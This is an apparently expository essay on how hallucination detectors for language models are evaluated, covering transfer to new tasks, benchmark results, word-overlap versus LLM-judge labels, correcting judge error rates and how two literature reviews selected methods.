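### Reasons to expect transfer

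Some benchmarks pool many kinds of text. Ji and colleagues described TRUE, which compares metrics across diverse tasks. The newer LLM-AggreFact consists of the ten human-labelled datasets on which *MiniCheck* compared GPT-4 with small checkers. These datasets range from news summaries to answers to experts' questions, so a checker that does well on all of them has probably learned something general about comparing a claim with a document. But a checker can have a good average and still do badly on one dataset, as GPT-4 did on LLM-AggreFact.

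Detectors that need no training have the advantage that they can't pick up the quirks of a training set, but trained ones sometimes work on new data too. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector trained only on GPT-4o-mini's answers. It also worked well on answers to maths problems from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, though less well on those from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

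Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on four types of task (chat, data-to-text, summaries and question answering) and tested it on those and six others. It did best on world knowledge and worst on code, neither of which was in its training data. They used examples of all ten types to choose the settings and the threshold, so the test wasn't completely blind. Still, training on one kind of task evidently doesn't rule out success on another, though it makes the result hard to predict.

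### Sixteen detectors under the same conditions

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Every detector scored the same answers, so differences in prompts or sampling can't explain the results. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models for six of the detectors. MIND, like SAPLMA, trains a classifier on hidden states, but it doesn't need labelled examples.

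| Detector | Questions | Answers from retrieved text | Summaries | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.74–0.81 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.75–0.83 | 0.60–0.73 |
| MIND | 0.75–0.78 | 0.63–0.84 | 0.59–0.67 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Perplexity | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.54–0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.55–0.63 |
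| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Stated confidence | 0.62–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.54–0.61 |

Some patterns carry over from model to model. MIND's score on questions hardly changes, and none of the 16 detectors scored above 0.70 on summaries with any of the four models. The ranking of the detectors is less stable. For every model, the best detector on questions was SAPLMA, MIND or PRISM, which all train on hidden states, but none of these three came first on code for any model.

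Semantic entropy did much worse here than the 0.80 that Kang and colleagues found. The question column averages eight datasets, including multiple-choice tests and questions about a passage, and the method had only five samples per question. The two results are compatible, but a developer who had seen only the earlier one would have overestimated how well the method would do on these datasets.

Even these figures are higher than a developer should expect on new data, for two reasons. First, the trained detectors could use 60% of each dataset for training, so the table shows what a developer might get after labelling data from the same source, which is easier than moving to a new one. Second, none of the roughly 500 AUROCs in the full results is below 0.50, although 16 lie between 0.50 and 0.51. Detectors that perform close to chance should score on both sides of 0.50, so Li, Fang and colleagues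 probably reversed any score that came out below it. The averages in *HalluScan* include a correction of this kind. Without labels, a developer can't see that a detector ranks answers backwards, and would end up flagging the correct ones.

### Metrics that disagree

If several detectors measured the same thing, their scores would at least rise and fall together. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested this with six types of metric, four datasets and 37 language models. Two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, came with labels to compare the metrics against. The table gives some of the results. Critic is a classifier trained on dialogue. K-BertScore measures how close an output is in meaning to its source. Q² turns the output into questions and compares the source's answers with the output's. The ensemble combines these three with GPT-4 and one other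 metric.

| Dataset | Critic | GPT-4 as judge | K-BertScore | Q² with NLI | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU dialogues | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Begin, TC dialogues | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Begin, WoW dialogues | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| HaluEval dialogues | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| HaluEval questions | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

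The figures for Critic and GPT-4 are class-weighted F1 scores, and the others are areas under the precision-recall curve, so comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across a row. Critic's score falls from 0.83 on one set of dialogues to 0.49 on another, which is no better than guessing. The ensemble's scores range from 0.96 to 0.42, and GPT-4's vary the least.

The rank correlations between metrics were mostly weak, and some of the apparent agreement was misleading. On two of the Begin datasets, K-BertScore and a consistency metric overlapped in more than 80% of their correct predictions because both labelled every response a hallucination. Most responses in those datasets are labelled hallucinations, so this was usually right. This imbalance can also inflate the areas in the table. Kulkarni and colleagues put guessing at 0.50, but on this measure guessing scores the share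 of positive cases, which may be well above 0.50.

Metrics also differ in how they score refusals. The Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low K-BertScores but good scores from Critic and GPT-4. Someone choosing between models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about Gemma depending on the metric.

### Summaries chosen because detectors disagreed

Disagreement between detectors can also help find hard cases, since at least one detector must be wrong. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) used it this way in *FaithBench*. They ran five popular detectors on summaries by ten language models, taken from a public leaderboard run by the company Vectara. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed garbled passages, 11 annotators, most of them specialists, labelled the remaining 660 summaries by hand.

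Bao and colleagues then tested 12 detectors on these summaries. Balanced accuracy ranged from 44.9% for GPT-3.5 to 57.7% for GPT-4 Turbo, so even the best detector did only slightly better than chance. The selection of disputed cases explains much of this poor performance. When two detectors disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on disputed cases is 50%, however accurate they are elsewhere. When five detectors split three to two, either two or three are right, so their average accuracy on such cases is between 40% and 60%.

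The five detectors that Bao and colleagues used to select the summaries averaged 51.5%. The other seven, whose scores the selection didn't constrain in the same way, averaged 53.7%. The summaries were therefore hard for other detectors too, although some of the seven are closely related to the five. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings apply only to hard cases. FaithBench is useful for finding a detector's weaknesses, but not for estimating its accuracy on ordinary summaries.

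Scores on FaithBench have since risen. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 84.0% for o3-mini and 79.5% for GPT-4o, using a prompting method called FaithJudge. GPT-4o had scored 56.3% in the original test with a plain prompt. The later version of FaithBench has 75 passages instead of 66, so the comparison isn't exact, but the 23-point difference for the same model suggests that a judge's score depends as much on the prompt as on the model.

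### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

Hidden states seemed likely to contain a signal that carries over to new subjects. If a model represents truth the same way in every subject, a classifier trained on its hidden states for trivia should also detect mistakes in arithmetic.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested this with probes, which are classifiers that read a model's hidden states, on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first found that probes work better when they read the hidden state at the answer itself. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", most earlier probes would read it at the end of the text. Reading it at the answer, here "Hartford", raised the AUROC for an instruction-trained Mistral model from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths.

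They then trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most of the scores were above 0.50, which suggests some transfer, but on new datasets the probes rarely beat a much simpler score that needs no training, the model's lowest output value for any token in the answer. The probes transferred best between tasks that require similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film roles.

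Two choices in the study's design also raised the probes' scores. Orgad and colleagues counted an AUROC of 0.30 as 0.70, reasoning that a reversed signal is still a signal, and they chose the layer and token that worked best on the dataset they were testing. A developer with no labels for the new task could do neither, so probes would probably do worse in practice. On this evidence, a probe is a reasonable choice for a narrow application with its own training data, but a poor one for a general chatbot.

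### Thresholds, prompts and long answers

A detector can still rank answers well on new data when its threshold no longer works. For example, if every score rises by 0.2 on new questions, the ranking stays the same, but a threshold of 0.5 flags many more answers.

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) measured this for 19 uncertainty methods. For each target recall, they found the threshold that achieved it on 500 calibration examples, then applied that threshold to 1,000 trivia questions. The error is the gap between the target and the actual recall, averaged over all targets from 0 to 1. The table gives this error for answers from Llama 3 8B, with thresholds set on three different datasets.

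| Method | Threshold set on trivia | Set on search queries | Set on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| SAPLMA | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| EigenScore | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

With an error of 0.255, someone who sets P(True) to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch only 55%, or might catch nearly all of them but also flag many correct ones. MARS, semantic entropy and two versions of Eccentricity were the only four of the 19 methods that kept the error below 0.10 in every test, including those on GPT-4o-mini. None of the four needs training, which supports the optimists' case. Stated confidence did badly even when the threshold was set on trivia, probably because models give so few different confidence values that no threshold can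 meet most targets.

Bakman and colleagues also changed the prompts. Adding typing errors or earlier conversation made little difference to most methods. Adding an instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation did more harm, especially to methods based on token probabilities with GPT-4o-mini, while methods that compare several answers were less affected. The paper treats this instruction as an attack, but a company might also give it to a customer-service bot without meaning any harm.

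Long answers need an extra step because most of these methods score a reply to a question, not a single claim within a longer text such as a biography. The approach that generally worked best was to write a question that the claim would answer, ask the model that question and score the new reply, treating the claim as highly uncertain if the reply didn't match it. Averaging over five such questions improved results further. Results were still clearly worse than on trivia, and worse for a broad mix of subjects than for biographies.

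### Errors made to order

Test sets also differ in where their errors come from. Belikova and Rykov call errors natural if a model made them while doing an ordinary task, and synthetic if somebody created them for the test, for example by inserting a false fact into a correct text. Semi-natural errors, which a model makes under conditions arranged to cause them, fall in between. For example, PsiloQA withholds the passage a model would need to answer the question.

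Synthetic errors are attractive because researchers know exactly where each one is and can make as many of each type as they want. But a detector may learn to recognise signs of how the errors were made, as BERT did with the wording of FEVER's false claims.

Inserted errors can also make tests of uncertainty methods misleading. If someone changes "1903" to "1911" in a sentence about Marie Curie, the model did not generate that year and may well give it a low probability. When a model writes "1911" unprompted, it does so because it gave that year a high probability. A detector based on token probabilities could therefore catch inserted errors but miss the errors that models generate in use.

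The size of this effect is unclear. Belikova and Rykov argue that performance on synthetic data doesn't necessarily transfer, but they don't measure the effect. Critic's results are consistent with their argument: it did well on Begin, which contains ordinary model responses, and badly on HaluEval, whose hallucinations ChatGPT generated for the benchmark. But Critic was trained on dialogue much like Begin's, and that similarity could explain the gap equally well. A fair test would run one detector on natural and synthetic errors of the same type, in the same kind of text.

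### When few claims are false

Suppose a detector catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, and suppose that these rates carry over perfectly. Its usefulness still depends on how many claims are false:

precision = (s × recall) / (s × recall + (1 − s) × false-alarm rate),

where s is the share of false claims. Shares vary enormously in practice. In *HalluScan*, small models got 93% of TruthfulQA wrong but only 2.5% of ARC-Challenge. The table works through 1,000 claims at four shares.

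| Share of false claims | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 744 | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 2.5% | 20 | 98 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

When 5% of claims are false, seven out of ten warnings are false alarms, and users will soon learn to ignore them. To restore precision to 0.90 at the same recall, the detector would have to wrongly flag less than 0.5% of true claims, down from 10%. At the other end of the table, a program that flags every claim gets a higher F1 than the detector. AUROC is the same in every row, so a buyer can't use it to predict how many warnings will be right.

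Many benchmarks contain plenty of errors, either by design or because they use weak models, while a company using a good model may see few. As models make fewer errors, a larger share of a detector's warnings will be wrong, unless the detector improves too.

### What to ask about a reported score

A buyer who reads that a detector has an F1 of 0.84 should first ask for its recall, its false-alarm rate and the share of errors in the test data. With the recall and false-alarm rate, the buyer can use the formula above to work out the precision for their own share of errors, which they can't do from the F1 alone.

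It also matters how much the test differed from the intended use. Testing a detector on part of the dataset it was trained and tuned on is easier than testing it on a customer's documents. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition on detecting hallucinations in Arabic answers, separates two levels of difficulty, with one task that has new questions but familiar models and another that has both new questions and new models. Few published scores are reported with such a clear distinction.

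The unit of scoring can also change between the test and the product, for example from single claims to whole answers. A false-alarm rate that is excellent for single claims can then be too high for long answers. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of true claims, its mistakes are independent, and the product marks an answer as unreliable when any claim is flagged, then an answer with 30 true claims has a 45% chance of being marked.

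The buyer has to label some of their own data, but even a small sample is useful. Bakman and colleagues used only 100 labelled examples to put 19 scores on a common scale and combine them, and the best combinations beat the best single method. Measuring recall takes more labels. If 5% of outputs are wrong, 1,000 labelled outputs contain about 50 errors, and a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points. A hundred outputs would be enough to show that the false-alarm rate is far higher than advertised, but they would contain only about five errors, too few to show how many the detector misses.

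## Can a language model supply the correct labels?

Suppose a quiz question is "What year was *Pride and Prejudice* published?" and the answer key is "1813". A model responds, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." This is correct, but a common automatic method labels it a hallucination because only one of its 12 words matches the key. A detector that correctly classifies the answer as not hallucinated then loses points.

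Every detector's score depends on whether the reference labels came from people, word overlap or a language-model judge. Human labelling is slow. The annotators for *Verifying the Verifiers* needed about four minutes per example, so 10,000 examples would take one person about 670 hours. In the MiniCheck tests, GPT-4 checked about 13,000 claims for $107. It's easy to see why most evaluations, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), either treat a judge's output as the truth or correct it only roughly.

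### Word overlap

The usual overlap measure for short answers is ROUGE-L, which researchers designed for scoring summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, and its F1 version is

ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × (words in the shared sequence) / (words in the answer + words in the key).

The *Pride and Prejudice* answer scores 2 × 1 / (12 + 1), or 0.15, which is below a common threshold of 0.3, so it is labelled a hallucination. At that threshold, if the key is a single word, every answer of more than five words fails. Wrong answers can also pass. If the key is "24 episodes", the answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5.

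Both examples come from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which tested how much this matters for detectors. Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answered about 11,600 questions from three datasets. The researchers labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini, which saw the answer key. They then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels. The table gives AUROCs for one of the datasets, NQ-Open, made up of real Google searches. eRank measures how spread out a model's hidden states are.

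| Detector | Mistral: word overlap | Mistral: judge | Llama: word overlap | Llama: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words or tokens in the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.521 | 0.605 |

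With word-overlap labels, the best detector for both models is the length of the answer. With the judge's labels, it is semantic entropy.

Perplexity's score for Mistral fell by 31%. The paper gives the fall as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score instead of the starting one. For Llama, the scores of perplexity, semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy rose slightly with the judge's labels when averaged over the three datasets, so the paper's conclusion that scores drop steeply for all methods doesn't hold for that model.

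Mistral fared worse because its answers were often long despite the instruction to be brief. ROUGE-L accepted 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers and the judge accepted 39.0%, so word overlap rejected at least four-fifths of the answers the judge accepted. When the prompt included five sample questions with short answers, ROUGE-L accepted 20.9% and the judge accepted 35.8%.

To check whether the judge was right, three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers. The published precision, recall and kappa figures are consistent only if people found 70 hallucinations. The judge and ROUGE-L each caught 67 of these, but the judge flagged 91 answers in total and ROUGE-L flagged 167. The judge therefore matched the human label on about 86% of the answers and ROUGE-L on about 48%. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so neither rate applies to ordinary answers. The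 judge is still clearly the better labeller, although about a quarter of the answers it flagged were correct.

### Detectors that measure length

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of label error. Errors unrelated to a detector's scores pull its AUROC towards 0.5, and they affect every detector alike. Errors that depend on something that also affects the scores, such as length, can make the AUROC too high or too low and change the ranking of detectors.

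Length affects many detectors, not just those that use the raw probability of a whole answer. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. ROUGE-L also penalises long answers, so a detector can score well by misjudging the same answers as the ROUGE-L labels. When the researchers repeated the content of Mistral's answers once, an AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935, although the repetition added no new information.

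Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four question-answering datasets, with seven ways of labelling the answers. Changing only the labels changed the ranking of the methods. Simple counts of tokens or characters were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning), but came last when the labels came from language-model judges. Four people also labelled each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them more than the other labelling methods did.

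Part of the problem was the ROUGE threshold, which earlier studies had set anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0. The best value varied between datasets. A simple fix is to use only ROUGE-L's recall, the share of the key's words that appear in the answer in the right order. The *Pride and Prejudice* answer then gets a perfect score, but so would an answer that listed every year from 1800 to 1820. This measure also agreed with people less well than the judges did.

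However, length can be a real signal of error, and Mistral's wrong answers did tend to be longer in *The Illusion of Progress*. With sample questions in the prompt and labels from the judge, the average length of several Mistral answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713, and only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. A new detector should therefore have to outperform answer length, whatever the source of the labels.

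### What counts as correct

Studies also give the judge different rules. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal to answer as a hallucination. *CHORD* (2026), a detection paper that also uses a judge instead of ROUGE, groups refusals with correct answers. The choice can affect a large part of a dataset. With sample questions in the prompt, Llama refused 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions. The judge labelled about 18% of all Llama's answers correct, so the share labelled "not hallucinated" would be 18% under the first rule and about 41% under the second. The second rule fits the usual definition of hallucination better, since "I don't know" contains no false claim about the subject.

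Vague answers cause similar problems. *Judging the Judges* (2024) instructed its human annotators to mark "December" as incorrect if the key has "December 20", but to accept extra detail as long as it isn't wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* reused these instructions. People without such instructions may be more lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions.

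| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

People and the judge agree on 88.3% of answers, but people put GPT-4o's accuracy at 72.0% and the judge puts it at 62.1%. The paper attributes the gap to the judge's strictness. For example, the judge rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. Under the rule about "December", some of those rejections would be right, so the gap may come partly from a difference in rules, which a better judge wouldn't remove.

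### The labelling model as a ceiling

Qi and colleagues argue that when a model supplies the labels, its ability limits the performance that anyone can measure. For example, a hypothetical benchmark might have 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, labeled by a model that misses 20% of the false claims and rejects 5% of the true ones.

| | Judge: false | Judge: true |
|---|---|---|
| Really false | 80 | 20 |
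| Really true | 45 | 855 |

A perfect detector would flag exactly the 100 false claims. It would disagree with the judge's labels on 65 claims, so its measured accuracy would be 93.5%. A copy of the judge would score 100%, although its real accuracy is 93.5%. A detector that repeated all the judge's mistakes and added 30 of its own would score 97%, which is higher than the perfect detector's score.

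AUROC is affected even more. Only 80 of the 125 claims labelled false are actually false, and a perfect detector's AUROC against these labels would be 0.81. A researcher who saw that figure would probably try to improve the detector, and any change that made it agree more with the judge would look like an improvement.

The ceiling matters less when detectors score far below it. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the detectors' scores, they multiply each AUROC's distance from 0.5 by about 0.62 on this benchmark. Detectors with real AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.80 would measure about 0.62 and 0.69, which are too low but still in the right order. Many of the uncertainty methods in earlier sections are in this range, so judge labels may be good enough to rank them.

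The condition about unrelated mistakes is the most likely to fail, because many detectors are language models or use one. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model supplies the labels and is part of the detector, errors in the labels and the detector will probably be correlated, and the detector's score may be too high. They add that judges' low error rate limits this effect. They also suggest that vocabulary or writing style might influence both a judge and a model's stated confidence, which would be much harder to notice than a shared bias about length.

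### Questions the judge can't answer

In *The Illusion of Progress*, GPT-4o-mini had the easy task of comparing a short answer with a key. A judge without a key also has to recall the correct answer or work it out.

*No Free Labels*, a study of language models as judges without human guidance, includes questions about finance and human labels for 1,200 responses. According to a vendor's summary of the study, *Enterprise AI Analysis*, judges performed poorly on questions they couldn't answer. Giving them a good reference answer written by a person greatly improved their agreement with human annotators and reduced their preference for their own answers.

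If this holds generally, a judge will make most of its mistakes on hard questions, where the models under test also make most of theirs. The judge's overall error rate, measured on a mixture of easy and hard questions, would then be too low for the answers that matter most to a detector. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* accounts for this problem by allowing the judge's error rates to differ between parts of the data.

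Writing reference answers is a remedy that takes fairly little work for short questions, because each question needs only one answer, however many models the researchers test. It works less well for long answers, since nobody can predict which 30 claims a model will make about a company's accounts. The judge then needs documents to check the claims against, and any gaps in those documents cause errors in the labels.

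Even with a marking scheme, a language model may not grade written arguments correctly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for a Polish appeals body. A language model's grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades, and one judge commented that AI could help with mechanical work but must never decide for people.

### Mistakes in human labels

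People don't always agree on what is correct, either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8, and three language models scored 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The answer reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave it minimal credit for that reason, while another thought the reasoning implied the section. This is a single example and isn't about hallucination, but the same kind of dispute arises whenever a source implies a claim without stating it. The models' closer agreement doesn't make their scores right, since they may all tend to give middling marks.

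*Verifying the Verifiers* looked for faulty labels in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Four language models checked each claim against its document. When at least one disagreed with the benchmark's label, three judges examined that model's reasoning for completeness, logic and faithfulness. If all three approved the reasoning, the example went to human annotators, which left them 344 examples to inspect.

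| Finding | Examples | Share of the 344 |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's label was wrong | 117 | 34% |
| The example was ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 20% |

Across the collection, 6.7% of the labels were wrong and 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous. For some ambiguous claims, the label depended on how exact a number had to be, such as "1000" for "1000.3". Another required knowing that the "Red Devils" are the football club Manchester United. The annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the inspected examples in the first round.

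After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter model fell from second to fifth place among nine systems. Its F1 score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but OpenAI o1's rose from 72.7 to 85.4. The original gap of 0.7 points between the two was far smaller than the rate of label errors.

The 16% figure may be too low or too high for other data. The researchers warn against applying it to the full benchmarks, and had already used a language model to discard about 42% of the original examples as unclear or impossible to verify. The cleaning also favours language models that resemble the four used to find the errors. People inspected a label only if one of the four disagreed with it, so a wrong label that all four accepted stayed in the data. The study excluded the four from its ranking, but o1 is closely related to one of them, o3-mini,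 and may share its errors.

Selection also explains why systems did so badly on the ambiguous examples, where o1 had an F1 of 9.4 and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B had 13.5. Each example was included because a strong model had disagreed with its label.

Training a judge on human labels doesn't avoid these problems. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that such a judge inherits the annotators' biases and inconsistencies. Human labels are still the better standard for most purposes, because people can look things up, explain their verdicts and settle disputes. But a single unchecked human label is weak evidence against a strong model's verdict. Among the 344 disputed examples, the benchmark's label was wrong more often than the model's.

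### Correcting a measured error rate

Anyone who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct its overall results without knowing which labels are wrong. In the benchmark with 1,000 claims, the judge labels 125 as false, for a measured error rate of 12.5%. The real rate is 10%. The two are related by

measured rate = (true rate × recall) + ((1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate),

where the recall and false-alarm rate are the judge's. Solving for the true rate gives

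true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate) = (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction, which dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that an uncorrected judge makes bad models look better than they are and good ones look worse. The judge in the example would measure a 40% error rate as 35% and a 2% error rate as 6.5%.

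Researchers have to estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled, and the correction is sensitive to errors in these estimates. If the researcher in the example estimated the false-alarm rate at 7% instead of 5%, the corrected error rate would be 7.5% instead of 10%. When few claims are false, the false-alarm rate affects the correction most, so the calibration set needs many true claims.

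Lee and colleagues therefore also give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the calibration. They simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels. The corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while the usual interval around the judge's raw score almost never did.

Instead of using the 200 labels to calibrate a judge, people could label 200 random claims and count the false ones. In the 10% example, this gives a margin of error of about 4.2 percentage points. Calibrating the judge with the same 200 labels gives about 4.5 points, even if the judge then labels an unlimited number of claims, so the judge doesn't improve the estimate. The formula that Lee and colleagues derive implies that a judge that is equally accurate on true and false claims must be right about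 93% of the time to beat direct counting at this error rate, or about 85% of the time when half the claims are false.

None of the seven language-model judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, was accurate enough to beat direct counting, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Both benchmarks measure preferences rather than facts, so factual labels could give different results.

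Calibrating a judge is more useful when researchers can reuse the calibration. The correction still works if a new set of answers contains more or fewer errors than the calibration set, as long as the judge catches the same share of false claims and wrongly rejects the same share of true ones. That assumption can fail when the answers come from a new model, for instance because the judge gives higher ratings to text in its own style. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to justify any calibration they share between models and to report the judge's error rates with confidence intervals.

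A corrected error rate also doesn't show which labels are wrong. A developer can learn from it that 10% of a model's claims are false, but not whether a detector that disagrees with the judge on 65 claims is better or worse than the judge.

### A workable mix of labels

For short questions with a reliable answer key, a judge from a different model family can probably supply most of the labels. A few hundred human labels on a random sample would be enough to check that the judge follows the intended rules about refusals and vague answers. These labels should be good enough to distinguish a detector with an AUROC of 0.65 from one with 0.80, but not one with 0.80 from one with 0.81.

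When a detector may be as good as the judge, people should concentrate on labelling the claims where the two disagree. In the example of the perfect detector, they would label 65 claims and side with the detector on every one. They should also label a random sample of the other 935, because the detector and the judge could both be wrong about the same claim. If a sample of 200 contained no such errors, the error rate among all 935 would very likely be below 1.5%. The detector's accuracy would then be at least 98.6%, rather than the 93.5% measured against the judge's labels.

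At four minutes a claim, two people labelling those 265 claims would need about 35 hours in total, compared with 133 hours for all 1,000. A weaker detector would produce more disagreements, and people could label a random sample of those too. Comparing the accuracy of two detectors is simpler, because only the claims on which their verdicts differ affect the difference in accuracy.

The annotators should give their verdicts before they see the judge's. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a university blog post, warns that people who correct a model's output can start approving it without properly checking it. The annotators for *Verifying the Verifiers* worked from the models' reasoning, which three judges had already approved, so they may have accepted some corrections too readily. Two people should label each disputed claim independently, and a third should settle any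 differences. If they still can't agree after checking the evidence, the claim should go into a separate ambiguous group, because neither verdict from a detector would be clearly wrong.

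## How the reviews treat reliability and judges

Many developers will rely on a review to choose a detector. Qi and colleagues cover the widest range of methods but test almost none of them. Kang and colleagues mainly cover uncertainty methods and publish test results for 16 detectors.

| | Qi and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How they found methods | Database search from January 2020 to July 2025, plus other routes | Not described |
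| Methods in the main tables | 105 | 35 |
| Own tests | Four detectors on four summaries | 16 detectors, two models, three datasets |
| Detector scores | None, apart from the verdicts on the four summaries | AUROC and PRR |
| Source of the labels | Type of label for each dataset, but not who assigned it | Options described, but not the one used |
| Performance on new data | Warning about trained detectors | Similar warning, no test |
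| Cost | Discussed without figures | One or several answers per method, no figures |
| Agreement with people | Discussed without figures | Only a warning that judges may be biased |
| Language-model judges | Detection method and source of labels | Detection method and source of labels |

### How the reviews found their methods

Qi and colleagues followed PRISMA, a standard that asks reviewers to record what they searched and why they left papers out. They searched DBLP, a computer science bibliography, for "hallucination", "factuality" or "faithfulness" combined with "evaluation", "assessment", "measurement", "benchmark" or "dataset".

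The database search produced 223 records. After removing duplicates, the reviewers assessed 138 papers and excluded 66, nearly all because they dealt with images or other media as well as text. That left 72. The reviewers added 147 papers from websites, conference proceedings and the reference lists of other papers, and excluded none of these. Two-thirds of the 219 works in the review therefore came from outside the database search.

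All 147 papers from this search passed a check that almost half of the database papers failed, so the reviewers presumably counted only papers they had already judged relevant. This is a reasonable way to find good papers, but another team couldn't repeat the search or find out which papers the reviewers had left out.

The search terms also leave out "detection", "verification" and "uncertainty". SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states, isn't among the 105 methods. The title of the paper that introduced it, "The internal state of an LLM knows when it's lying", contains none of the search terms. Of the 35 uncertainty methods in Kang and colleagues' main table, only seven appear in Qi and colleagues' tables: semantic entropy, semantic entropy probes, EigenScore, Lookback Lens, HaloScope, cross-examination and a method based on attention scores. Someone who used only the larger review's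 tables would miss the two trained detectors that did best on short answers in the smaller review. MiniCheck, a small model trained to compare claims with documents, is missing from both reviews' tables.

Qi and colleagues applied some of their rules loosely. Their tables include methods from 2018 and 2019, before the search period. Their rules also exclude methods that rely purely on human evaluation, but the tables list "Human Evaluation" as the method for one entry, a study of commercial legal research tools. These additions do little harm, but they make the count of 105 less exact.

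Kim and colleagues used a much simpler rule for their audit. They selected papers with "hallucination" in the title from five conferences. This rule misses even more of the relevant work, including papers with only "factuality" or "uncertainty" in the title, but anyone can repeat the search, and readers can see what kind of paper it misses.

### One method under several headings

Qi and colleagues sort detectors into reference-based, reference-free and LLM-based methods. The first two groups depend on whether the method uses evidence, and the third on whether a language model does the judging, so the groups overlap. For example, a judge that compares a summary with its source is both reference-based and LLM-based. Their diagram of the field lists both SAC3 and the cross-examination method LM vs LM twice, once as consistency methods and once as methods in which language models check one another.

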